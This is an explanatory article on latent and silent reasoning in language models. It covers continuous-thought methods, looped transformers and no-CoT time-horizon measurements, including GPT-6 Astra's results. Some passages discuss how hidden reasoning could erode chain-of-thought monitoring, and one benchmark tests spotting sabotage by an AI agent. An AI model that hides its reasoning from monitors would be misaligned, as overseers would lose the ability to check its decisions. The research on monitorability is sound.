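In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) traced the individual intermediate values. They used CODI to train small three-layer models on a task where each step depends on the previous one. Each step multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

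On this two-step version, the researchers could read the middle value, 5, at all six continuous thoughts. The last input went directly to the answer position, where the model combined it with the middle value. Activation patching showed that only the earliest positions in the silent phase mattered. When a false second input made the answer wrong, restoring the correct state at the later thoughts did not fix it, so the model did not need all six. With three steps, both middle values appeared.

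From four steps on, the pattern changed. Only the last one or two middle values were readable, even in sequences of 31 steps, and increasing the number of thoughts to 20 didn't reliably bring back the earlier ones. The accuracy also suggests that the model wasn't keeping track of everything. It depended heavily on the number used for the division:

| Divide by | Written steps | Answers only | CODI |
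|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 5% | 9% |
| 47 (prime) | 91% | 2% | 8% |
| 46 = 2 × 23 | 94% | 6% | 17% |
| 50 = 2 × 5 × 5 | 100% | 26% | 44% |
| 48 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 100% | 46% | 91% |

Liang and Pan explain this by how much of the earlier calculation still affects the answer. When the divisor is 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders, so most of the earlier calculation no longer matters. Of the inputs from 1 to 49, 59% share a factor with 50 and erase at least some information. A model can then do fairly well by following only the last few steps. When the divisor is prime, no step erases anything, and the model has to keep track of every step. The explanation also fits 46, where most of the steps that erase information only halve the possibilities, and CODI does nearly as badly as with a prime.

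CODI therefore did well mainly where the sequence could be shortened. The model that wrote its steps usually didn't need a shorter sequence, though it got only 29% with 43. These models are tiny, and larger ones may use their continuous thoughts better. But the result is a reason to be cautious about scores on word problems, where nobody knows how many steps a model could skip.

### How large is the gap on harder problems?

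By late 2026, the best methods had nearly closed the gap on GSM8K. The usual harder test is GSM-Hard, which puts much larger numbers into the same kind of problem. Solgi and colleagues compared several methods on it, including their own LoRi, which also uses a short series of continuous thoughts:

| Model | Answers only | CODI | LoRi | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7.4% | 8.1% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
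| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.1% | 12.8% | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.5% | 15.0% | 21.9% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 15.5% | 26.1% | 34.3% |

On the largest model, LoRi was slightly better than written steps on GSM8K (79.3% against 76.6%) but eight points worse on GSM-Hard. On GSM-Hard, LoRi kept about two thirds of the accuracy gain from written steps, and CODI kept about a quarter. The gap to written steps was wider for the two larger models than for the two smaller ones, because the larger models gained more from writing steps out.

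*Sep-Latent* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap. During training, the method gradually limits how much the model can attend to the words of each written step, which pushes the information into the commas and full stops between steps. It then trains continuous thoughts to match the hidden states at those separators, and the model determines when to stop. With about five thoughts per problem, Llama 3.2 1B got 56.8% on GSM8K and 13.1% on GSM-Hard, compared with 56.2% and 13.9% when it wrote about 25 tokens. However, Solgi and colleagues got 20.1% on GSM-Hard from the same model with written steps. Against that score, Sep-Latent would be seven points behind, about as far as LoRi. The gap between a method and written steps therefore depends partly on how well the researchers trained the model that writes the steps.

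In *Thinking in Latents*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) got weaker results with a method that keeps most of the model's weights fixed. They attach a few vectors to the question, and the model rewrites these vectors on each pass until they stop changing, usually after three or four passes. Llama 3.2 1B scored 17% on GSM8K with this method, compared with 23% with written steps and 10.5% with neither.

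The best scores come from mixing continuous thoughts with text. *TAC-CoT* (Do, Bae and colleagues, 2026) replaces the explanations with continuous thoughts but keeps calculator calls and their results as text. Qwen3-4B scored 54% on GSM-Hard this way, compared with 49% when it wrote out all its reasoning and used the same calculator. Without the calculator, it scored 46%, compared with 44% for full written reasoning, but still needed 77 forward passes per problem. CODI needs about 17 on smaller models. Much of the difference in passes probably comes from the model writing out the calculations itself. If so, the method removes the words around the numbers and keeps the numbers, much as Zhu and colleagues did when they shortened their model's working.

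The largest model in these comparisons has eight billion parameters, and even GSM-Hard requires only a few steps of grade-school reasoning. The gap may be much larger on competition mathematics, where solutions are longer and a method that keeps only the last few results would fail more often.

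## Does running the same layers several times replace written steps?

A continuous thought gives a model another pass through its layers by adding a position to the text. A looped transformer makes the extra pass at the same position. It feeds the output of a stack of layers back in as input, and the same layers process it again before the model produces a token. The weights don't change between loops, so looping adds depth without adding parameters. The idea dates from 2018, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses it.

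### Two passes through 22 layers

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin released in July 2026, is a simple example of reusing layers. As the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains, every token passes through the model's 22 layers in order, then through the same 22 layers again with the same weights, for a total of 44 layer runs.

| Design | Sets of weights | Layer runs per token | Attention memory per token |
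|---|---|---|---|
| 22 layers, used once | 22 | 22 | 22 layers' worth |
| 22 layers, used twice | 22 | 44 | 44 layers' worth |
| 44 different layers | 44 | 44 | 44 layers' worth |

Reusing the layers saves only weight storage. They hold about three billion parameters, while 44 different layers of the same size would hold about six billion. The model still needs as much computation and as large a KV cache as it would with 44 different layers. The KV cache stores information about earlier tokens for use in processing later ones, and each pass needs its own cache because it produces different values. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that delay and cache memory both grow in proportion to the number of loops. When Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, ran the model on a Mac, the doubled attention memory was a serious obstacle to long tasks. As *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026)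 notes, loops don't lengthen the text, whereas written steps and pause tokens do.

According to the developers' report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), sharing one cache between the two passes halved memory use but made the model worse. Using more than two passes added little and made training less stable and considerably slower. Building the loop in from the start worked much better than adding it to a finished model. The resulting base model scored 93% on GSM8K, up from 86% for its predecessor, but the training data had also improved, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the loop.

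Running the layers twice adds very little serial depth compared with writing. Writing 500 tokens would give a 22-layer model a depth of about 500 × 22 = 11,000 layers. A second loop raises the limit for an immediate answer from 22 layers to 44, as much as one extra written token would. This comparison slightly understates what a loop adds, because a loop passes on the whole vector at every position and not just a choice of token. Still, 44 layers would allow fewer than two layers per result in a chain of 30 dependent results.

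### A small stack that does the work of a deep one

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that runs a few layers repeatedly can match one of the same total depth whose layers are all different. One task was to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps. In another, the model read 256 letters, found the previous occurrence of the last letter, moved to the letter after it, and repeated this 32 times. The third used school-style arithmetic problems written as equations.

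| Task | One layer | One layer, looped | Different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100% (12 layers) |
| Letter search, 32 hops | 49% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Equations | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

On these tasks, performance depended on depth and hardly at all on the number of distinct weights. Six layer runs are far too few to follow 32 hops one at a time, so the models must have combined hops, much as one can combine shuffles in pairs.

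The researchers then trained language models of up to a billion parameters on ordinary text and compared them on questions that depend on memorized facts, questions about a passage in the prompt, and small logic exercises such as "a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b, what is d?"

| Layers | Memorized facts | Given passage | Logic exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 13.8% | 19.4% |
| 4, looped 6 times | 6.7% | 26.2% | 56.9% |
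| 12 | 8.2% | 26.9% | 35.7% |
| 12, looped twice | 9.3% | 30.8% | 51.2% |
| 24 | 11.2% | 33.9% | 47.5% |

Looping always helped, but the looped models overtook the 24-layer model only on the logic exercises. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth, so going from one loop to two helped about as much as going from six to twelve, and further loops soon added little.

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that, for any transformer that writes m chain-of-thought steps, a looped transformer with only a few more layers can give the same result after m loops, if m blank tokens follow the question. Each loop fills in one blank position, and the next loop uses the result, just as the original model writes one token after another. Imitating 500 written tokens this way still takes 500 loops and 500 blank tokens, and because each loop runs over every position, the looped model does much more computation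 than the original.

### Choosing the number of loops

A model with a variable number of loops could use more of them on harder problems. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. Two layers read the input, four form the loop, and two turn the result into a prediction. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, which gives a depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Every loop also receives the output of the first two layers again, so that information about the question isn't lost. In an earlier attempt, the model learned to ignore what the previous loop had computed, and 32 loops did no better than one.

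The successful model could run with any number of loops at test time. On HellaSwag, where it picks a sensible ending for a short description, accuracy levelled off at about eight loops. Elsewhere the paper contradicts this by giving 45% for eight loops and 65% for 32, probably because it mixes two ways of scoring. Accuracy on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, improved with more than eight loops. On a set of hard science questions, 8 to 12 loops were enough when the prompt contained no solved examples, but with 25 or more examples the model kept improving up to about 32 loops.

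On GSM8K, the model solved none of the problems with one loop and 35% to 42% of them with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the researchers graded the answer format. But it also wrote out its working, so the loops improved each written step rather than replacing the steps.

ByteDance's Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, describe, decides for itself when to stop. It comes in two sizes, with 24 and 48 layers, and loops the whole stack up to four times, so the larger one can reach 192 layer runs. The developers started with eight loops but cut them to four because training was unstable. After each loop t, a small gate gives a probability λₜ of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop n, for n below four, is

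1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

and the model stops once this passes a threshold that the user sets. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the total is 0.2 after one loop, 0.6 after two and 0.84 after three. With a threshold of 0.8, the model stops after the third loop, and with 0.5 after the second.

By default, the gate learns to use every loop, because later loops make better predictions and so get more of the training. The developers therefore rewarded it for spreading its choices across the loops, then trained it separately to continue only when another loop would noticeably reduce the error. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering many subjects, the smaller model got about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, close to its 67% with all four. But Raschka notes that the released code runs all four loops before it picks an output, so users of that version save no time.

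Adding loops beyond the four used in training makes Ouro worse:

| Loops | MMLU, smaller model | AIME 2024, larger model with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 3% |
| 2 | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | 67% | 70% |
| 4 | 67% | 65% |
| 8 | 64% | 39% |

AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, so the difference between three and four loops means little. The fall to 39%, however, is large. To get longer reasoning from Ouro, a user has to let it generate more text.

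### Better reasoning with the same number of facts

Looping reuses weights, so it should not help a model store more information. In the Ouro study, Zhu and colleagues tested this with small models trained on invented biographies. The models stored about two bits per parameter with or without looping.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size* (also titled *Beyond Parameters*), got the same result with a sequence of 640,000 random numbers. Their measure is weaker because it records how confident the model is about each number, not whether it is right. In a separate test on arithmetic problems with 15 operations, looping raised a four-layer model's accuracy from 46% to 62%, about the same as a 12-layer model with three times as many parameters. These models wrote out their solutions, so here too looping was combined with written steps. More depth didn't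 always help, and one model did worse with 32 layer runs than with 16.

The best evidence about silent reasoning comes from another experiment in the Ouro study, in which models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing out steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a model with three layers looped four times got 92% right, while a model with 12 different layers got 35%. Six layers looped twice also got 35%, which suggests that the number of repetitions matters as well as the total depth. All the models had the same training budget, so the 12-layer model might have caught up with more training.

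Geiping and colleagues suggest that their model, too, lacks facts rather than ability. When the prompt supplied a relevant fact, its score on a set of science questions rose from 38% to 49%. But Pythia 12B, an older model without loops, gained even more, from 35% to 48%, so this comparison provides little evidence about looping.

Questions that combine two facts need both memory and reasoning, and a second pass through the layers should help with them. In the earlier example, a model identifies John Lennon too late to look up his marriage. If it runs its layers again, Lennon is already in the vector when it reaches the layer that stores that fact. The model then doesn't need a second copy of the fact in its upper layers, which would explain how looping can improve the combining of facts without increasing storage. Zhang and colleagues' small transformer, which combined facts much better when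 it ran its layers twice, supports this account. So does the Ouro study, which reports that loops helped on multi-hop questions about invented people.

Two passes won't be enough for every chain. In the worst case, each fact is stored in an earlier layer than the one before it, so every hop needs its own pass. If each fact were stored in one random layer, a chain of six lookups would need 3.5 passes on average. The model may also represent Lennon in a form unsuited to the lookup. A loop could help with this too, because training with one forces the layers to work with their own output. That may be why Nanbeige's developers got better results when they built the loop in from the start.

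### Would more layers do the same?

Many of these comparisons give the looped model more computation. The unlooped version of Geiping and colleagues' model ran eight layers, while the looped version ran 132. Ouro's smaller model uses roughly as much computation as an ordinary model four times its size. Researchers have to compare models that use the same amount of computation to find out whether looping itself has any advantage.

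With ordinary models, looping a block usually works less well than using the same compute to run different blocks. *SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, cites work by Schwethelm and colleagues, who found that running a block r times helps about as much as having r^0.46 different blocks. Two loops are then equivalent to 1.38 different blocks and four to 1.89, although they take as much compute as two and four blocks. But the looped models in that comparison also had fewer parameters, so they could store less, and this alone may explain why they did worse.

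SMELT removes the difference by using a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains many small networks and each token uses only a few of them, so adding experts doesn't increase the computation per token. In one case, SMELT runs the middle six of 12 layers twice. To offset the extra computation, it shortens the vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056, and to restore the lost parameters, it raises the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. It also adjusts the attention heads to keep the KV cache about the same size.

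One set of small models answers the question directly. All of them cost about the same to run and have about the same number of parameters, and a lower error means better predictions of unseen text:

| Design | Layer runs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 12 | 1.9445 |
| 18 layers | 18 | 1.9542 |
| 12 layers, middle half twice | 18 | 1.9257 |
| 12 layers, middle half three times | 24 | 1.9385 |
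| 12 layers, middle half four times | 30 | 1.9360 |

Adding six repeated layers improved the model, while adding six different ones made it worse because it had to be thinner to stay within the budget. The researchers suspect that repeated layers are easier to train because each also learns from its later run, which is closer to the output. They trained each design only once, and the differences are small, but the advantage of two loops held in models with up to 54 billion parameters. In these models, using two loops reduced the training compute needed to reach a given error by an estimated 6.8% to 18%.

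An experiment by Saunshi and colleagues suggests that part of the benefit doesn't come from extra depth. They trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed each group of four layers to resemble the next. The penalty didn't improve text prediction, but it raised accuracy from 29% to 36% on mathematical word problems and from 48% to 57% on the logic exercises, without changing the depth. Similar layers seem to favour general procedures that a model can apply repeatedly.

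SMELT's gains have a similar pattern. In the largest models, looping improved scores on symbolic problems by 1.9 points more than expected from the lower error, and on world knowledge by only 0.1. These effects are small compared with what written steps add on GSM8K.

The second pass may also largely repeat the work of the first. In SMELT's largest model, each layer changed the vectors in much the same direction on both passes, but more strongly on the second. In a bracket-matching task, one attention head put 60% of its attention on the start of the text, which held nothing useful, and 24% on the solved examples during the first pass. On the second pass, it put 85% on the examples. The head was doing the same lookup more accurately, not adding a further step of reasoning. The researchers didn't trace a problem with many dependent steps, where the two passes might differ more.

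### Moving a written chain into the loops

Developers of looped models have mostly used loops and written reasoning together. The first stage of Nanbeige's fine-tuning was largely science and mathematics reasoning, and a later stage rewarded the model for keeping its chains of thought short rather than omitting them. Ouro's reasoning versions learned from 8.3 million examples, mainly in mathematics and programming.

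Geiping and colleagues proposed training written chains into the loops, the way Deng, Choi and Shieber trained them into ordinary layers. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) tries something similar. It compresses a written chain into a fixed number of vectors and trains a looped model to refine them all together, instead of producing them one after another as Coconut does. The loops supply the serial depth and the extra positions hold the intermediate results, both of which Saunshi and colleagues needed for their proof. Such a model would still depend on extra positions, and its depth would be limited by how many loops its developers can train without the instability that made Ouro's developers settle for four.

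## How much can the strongest models do without written reasoning?

Most experiments on loops and continuous thoughts use small models, because the researchers have to train or modify them. The strongest commercial models are closed, so outsiders can only test how well they answer without written reasoning. Greenblatt did this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), where Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of the competition problems right without filler tokens.

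A score like this depends heavily on how hard the problems are, so researchers convert scores into a no-CoT time horizon. This is how long humans take to do tasks of which the model can complete 50% without written reasoning.

### From scores to minutes

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, used time horizons to measure software agents that can write as much as they like. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, applies the same method to models that must answer immediately. It describes the results of their June 2026 paper *Think Fast*, which Greenblatt co-authored. The paper covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, programming, general knowledge and strategic reasoning.

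The calculation has five steps:

1. Stop the model from reasoning in writing, using a prompt suited to each benchmark and restrictions on the format of the answer.
2. Score every question, and adjust the scores so that guessing counts as zero.
3. Estimate how long each question takes a person.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of that time.
5. Find the time at which the curve passes through 50%.

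The curve is a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If t is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because P is one half when t equals h. The exponent s determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 3 minutes and s is 0.5, a model would solve two thirds of 45-second tasks, half of 3-minute tasks and one third of 12-minute tasks.

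The human times are the weakest part of the method. They are meant to be averages for a person with a calculator, pencil and paper, but only some benchmarks came with such data. For others, the researchers ran small trials, and for the rest they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the times from examples. Because a person with a calculator needs only a few seconds for a four-digit multiplication, a model gets very little credit for doing one without written reasoning.

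Ward and colleagues therefore used a second measure that doesn't depend on how long humans take. They had o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times with written reasoning, and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. This comes closer to measuring how much written reasoning a model can do without, but it still depends on how wordy o3-mini is and leaves out any question that o3-mini never solved.

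### A doubling about once a year

GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon of the 14 models on both measures:

| | Human time | o3-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 3 minutes | About 1,500 |
| Doubling time | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% interval for the doubling time | 167 to 691 days | 341 to 571 days |
| Trend extended to 2028 | About 7 minutes | About 3,700 |
| Trend extended to 2030 | About 25 minutes | About 12,000 |

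The researchers got the intervals by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of benchmarks, questions and model answers. The interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The trend is more dependable than any single model's horizon. Its doubling time changed little when the researchers dropped any one model or kept only the questions with measured human times. Calculated separately for each subject area, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days.

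METR found that the horizon of agents that can write out their reasoning doubles every 182 days. If both trends held, the horizon with writing would grow about fourfold in a year, while the horizon without it would double. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of task differ. But Ward and colleagues found that the trends diverged only after GPT-4, and conclude that most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning.

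Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on what models can do without written reasoning, because reasoning models rarely have to give a bare answer and a better prompt might improve their results. However, some benchmarks include questions that a model can answer from memory, which lengthens the measured horizon without any reasoning. Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes of human-equivalent thought might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction, but probably not for a complicated long-term plan.

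### GPT-6 Astra outgrows the tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Within days, the *Think Fast* researchers ran it on 37 of their benchmarks, 31 with short answers and six with longer ones. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37, all with short answers. GPT-5.5 had reached that level on four.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
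|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect questions | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Stories about what each character believes | 59% | 99% |
| Predicting the results of program tests | 54% | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind a pattern) | 28% | 92% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder patterns) | 1% | 55% |

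Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, and the average gain was 19.5 percentage points. It answered the lookup questions perfectly, even with ten hops, but scored 20% on the six-step chain from Einstein to boron, probably because the Einstein question requires the model to recall facts that a lookup test supplies.

Astra was tested under different conditions from earlier models. A new prompt told it to operate in "immediate-recall mode" and give its answer as the first token. It answered each question once, whereas earlier models had eight attempts. The testers doubt that these changes matter much. OpenAI's system reported essentially no reasoning tokens.

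High scores are a problem for the calculation, because a test that a model nearly always passes doesn't show where the model would start to fail. The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks is almost flat, with an exponent s of only 0.276. On this curve, the success rate is 80% for problems that take a person one minute and falls to 50% at 2.5 hours. If the curve continued, Astra would solve about a third of 32-hour problems without writing anything down, which is very hard to believe.

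### Ten benchmarks that don't exist

To get a more plausible estimate, the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks of 500 questions each, with human times from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get all of those questions wrong. This steepens the curve and lowers the 50% point from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. The testers' own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

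The result depends on how many imaginary benchmarks they add. The table shows the middle estimate from repeated random samples, which differs somewhat from the single fit to all the data:

| Imaginary benchmarks, starting at 2 hours | Middle estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
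| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

The testers chose ten to balance the ten benchmarks on which Astra scored almost perfectly. They argue that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, and that a fuller collection would have included longer versions on which it scored zero.

One reader objected that nothing in the data justifies giving Astra a zero on every longer test. Based on the existing scores, this reader wouldn't have been surprised if Astra solved 60% of tasks that take people two to four hours. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success doesn't fall with task length the way the curve assumes. If it had one, it would probably be above eight minutes.

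The objection is a good one, and it affects the upper end of the range more than the lower. The upper limit of one hour exists only because of the assumed zeros. The lower limit is between 6 and 13 minutes in every version that uses only the short-answer benchmarks, with or without imaginary ones. When they left out the benchmarks on which Astra's scores hardly varied, instead of adding imaginary ones, they got an estimate of 9 minutes, which they consider too low.

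The imaginary benchmarks affect the 80% horizon much less. It is one minute without them and a minute and a half with them, and including the six benchmarks with longer answers raises these figures only slightly, to 1.1 and 1.8 minutes. Short tasks largely determine this part of the curve, and there are plenty of real short tasks. Astra can therefore do about a minute or two of human work by silent reasoning if it needs to be right four times out of five.

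OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a separate measurement, based only on competition mathematics, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3.6 minutes. At the rate Ward and colleagues found, this more than eightfold increase would have taken about three years.

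The institute warns that Astra's figure may be inflated by contamination, since some of the problems or their solutions may have been in the training data. The mathematics problems in the other study give a similar horizon, with a middle estimate of 24 minutes and an interval from 17 to 41. Those are also competition problems that Astra could have seen, so the similar result doesn't remove the concern.

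Contamination is a less likely explanation for the improvement as a whole. Subramani, who ran the Einstein prompts, suspected it at first but largely dropped the idea after Astra also did well on newly written questions. Another independent tester generated random chains of calculations, such as b = b − d followed by d = a + 1, and asked for the final value of one variable. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as Sol could. A model could sometimes predict the result without following every step, so the tester wrote new versions with operations that rule out the obvious shortcuts. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still outperformed the others by a factor of about three.

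This comparison is harder to make with Anthropic's models. The same tester tried Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but the service blocked the requests as a suspected attempt to copy the model. Subramani also thinks it may be difficult to keep Claude models from doing any reasoning.

### Short puzzles that Astra still fails

The overall horizon conceals enormous differences between tasks. The same method can give a horizon for a single benchmark, as long as the model's scores on it vary enough:

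| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Language puzzles | 31% | 52% | 32 minutes |
| Spotting sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions | 56% | 54% | 2.6 hours |

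KenKen is a number puzzle like sudoku, in which groups of cells must also produce a given sum, product or other result. In the Tower of London, the player moves beads between pegs to reach a target arrangement. The score there is high even though the horizon is short, because most of the puzzles take people only a few seconds.

Sudoku and KenKen are probably hard for a model that can't write out its reasoning because the cells constrain each other. A person often tries a digit, follows its consequences and goes back if they lead to a contradiction. A model that answers immediately can't go back, so it has to consider many possibilities in parallel or find the answer some other way. Chess puzzles also require looking ahead, yet Astra gained 44 points on them and only 6 on sudoku, possibly because chess positions contain familiar patterns that suggest a good move and sudoku grids have fewer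 of them.

The last row of the table shows a different problem with measuring silent reasoning in human time. A person may need hours to check a long record of an agent's actions, but much of that time is spent reading. A model processes the whole record in parallel and may then need few dependent steps to reach a decision. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Astra on this test, so a horizon of 2.6 hours here is not evidence that the newer model improved.

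*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes 16 benchmarks with usable individual horizons. Their median is about four minutes, close to GPT-5.5's overall horizon of three minutes. But this selection leaves out everything that is easy for Astra, so the median understates the model's ability.

Subramani gives further examples of short tasks that Astra fails. In one, the model sees a coded phrase with its solution, "Think step by step", and has to decode a second phrase. Each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet, so "oy" becomes "t". Once the rule is known, each pair can be decoded separately, so a model could decode many in parallel. Astra and Sol each got 0 of 20 attempts right. The likely obstacle is finding the rule, which the model has to do before it can produce the first letter of its answer.

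Astra has a half-hour horizon on mathematics. Without written reasoning, it can solve some problems that take people that long, but it fails others that take them 15 seconds. The horizon is therefore more useful for comparing models on the same tests than for predicting what one model can do on a new kind of task.

### Why did Astra improve so much?

Shortly before the release, the news outlet The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that several safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited their use of the technique so that the model's reasoning would remain legible.

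Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is the source of the earlier statement that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. He also said that monitoring chains of thought was becoming harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". None of this confirms that Astra uses loops. As Raschka points out, a model could also reach twice GPT-4's depth with twice as many ordinary layers.

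The statement is less precise than it sounds. Pachocki didn't say how OpenAI measures depth, and its method may differ from that of Sheffield and colleagues. Astra could also be considerably deeper than Sol even if both are within a factor of two of GPT-4, since a model with twice GPT-4's depth is four times as deep as a model with half of it.

A looped model can also have more depth than its number of loops suggests. In some designs, the first loop at one token can use what a later loop computed at the previous token. A long series of steps can then run from token to token through these internal results without passing through the text, so the depth grows with the length of the text. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra works this way, and that design would be hard to reconcile with what the company has said.

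Even a modest increase in depth could have a large effect on some tasks. According to the line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their experimental results, going from 12 layers to 24 raises the longest sequence a model can manage from about 55 permutations to about 310. Performance can therefore improve by a larger factor than depth does, though a model can regroup the permutations in this task very efficiently, and other tasks may not allow that.

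Raschka thinks Astra probably uses loops but that they explain little of its success, which came mainly from better training methods and data. Astra reaches a given accuracy with fewer tokens than Sol, but Raschka argues that this need not indicate hidden reasoning, because more capable models make fewer mistakes and go back less often. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna likewise needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and few people conclude from this that Sol uses hidden reasoning.

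This is a reasonable explanation for shorter chains of thought, but a less satisfying one for answers with no chain, because a model that makes fewer mistakes still has to identify Belgrade before it can find the airport's name. Subramani makes this objection to OpenAI, which attributes the improvement to greater intelligence and denies that recurrence or training against written reasoning caused it. Some specific mechanism must let Astra retrieve and combine more facts before it answers, and a model could be more intelligent without that mechanism if it did the same work in writing.

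Subramani favors looping as the candidate, because a second pass gives the model another chance to look up facts stored in its early layers and carries over more information than a single token would. This fits the earlier experiments in which small models became much better at combining facts when they ran the same layers twice.

But the measured benefits of looping in larger models have been much smaller than Astra's gains. SMELT's second loop, for example, improved scores on symbolic problems by only 1.9 points more than expected, while Astra gained 56 points on cause-and-effect questions and 64 on ARC-AGI-1. Silent reasoning had also improved in earlier years without a new architecture, with the horizon doubling about once a year. Better training could have taught Astra to use its depth more fully, whether or not it has loops.

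Looping may well account for part of the improvement, especially on chains of recalled facts, but probably not most of it. Only OpenAI could test this on Astra, by training two versions on the same data with the same amount of computation, one with loops and one without, and comparing their immediate answers.

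## Can slow reasoning become fast by degrees?

The no-CoT horizon has doubled about once a year, so strong models can now immediately answer some problems that earlier models could solve only by writing out a chain of thought. The chain needed for a given problem could shrink with each new model until none is needed, or models could need most of the chain until one suddenly needs none. In the second case, a chain that has shrunk by half may be no closer to disappearing.

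### How short can a written chain get?

The simplest way to shorten a chain is to ask for a shorter one. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, gave models from 2024 three sets of mathematics problems with 31 different instructions, such as "be concise" or "use at most 50 words". These are some of the results on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro:

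| Instruction | GPT-4o | Tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 81% | 586 | 81% | 324 |
| Be concise | 80% | 415 | 78% | 227 |
| Only numbers or equations | 79% | 222 | 77% | 130 |
| No proper grammar | 79% | 189 | 77% | 173 |
| Only bullet points | 75% | 185 | 76% | 167 |
| Only the final answer | 42% | 10 | 48% | 8 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell two points when it cut two thirds of its reasoning text, and another 37 points when it cut nearly all of the rest. When the researchers plotted accuracy against length, the results for almost all the instructions fell on one smooth curve, so the length of the chain mattered much more than its style.

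The results for single questions looked very different. On one problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right under nearly every instruction that led it to write more than about 53 tokens, and wrong under the others. Lee, Che and Peng call this minimum the question's token complexity, τ. If t is the number of tokens the model writes, their hypothesis is that

the answer is correct if and only if t ≥ τ

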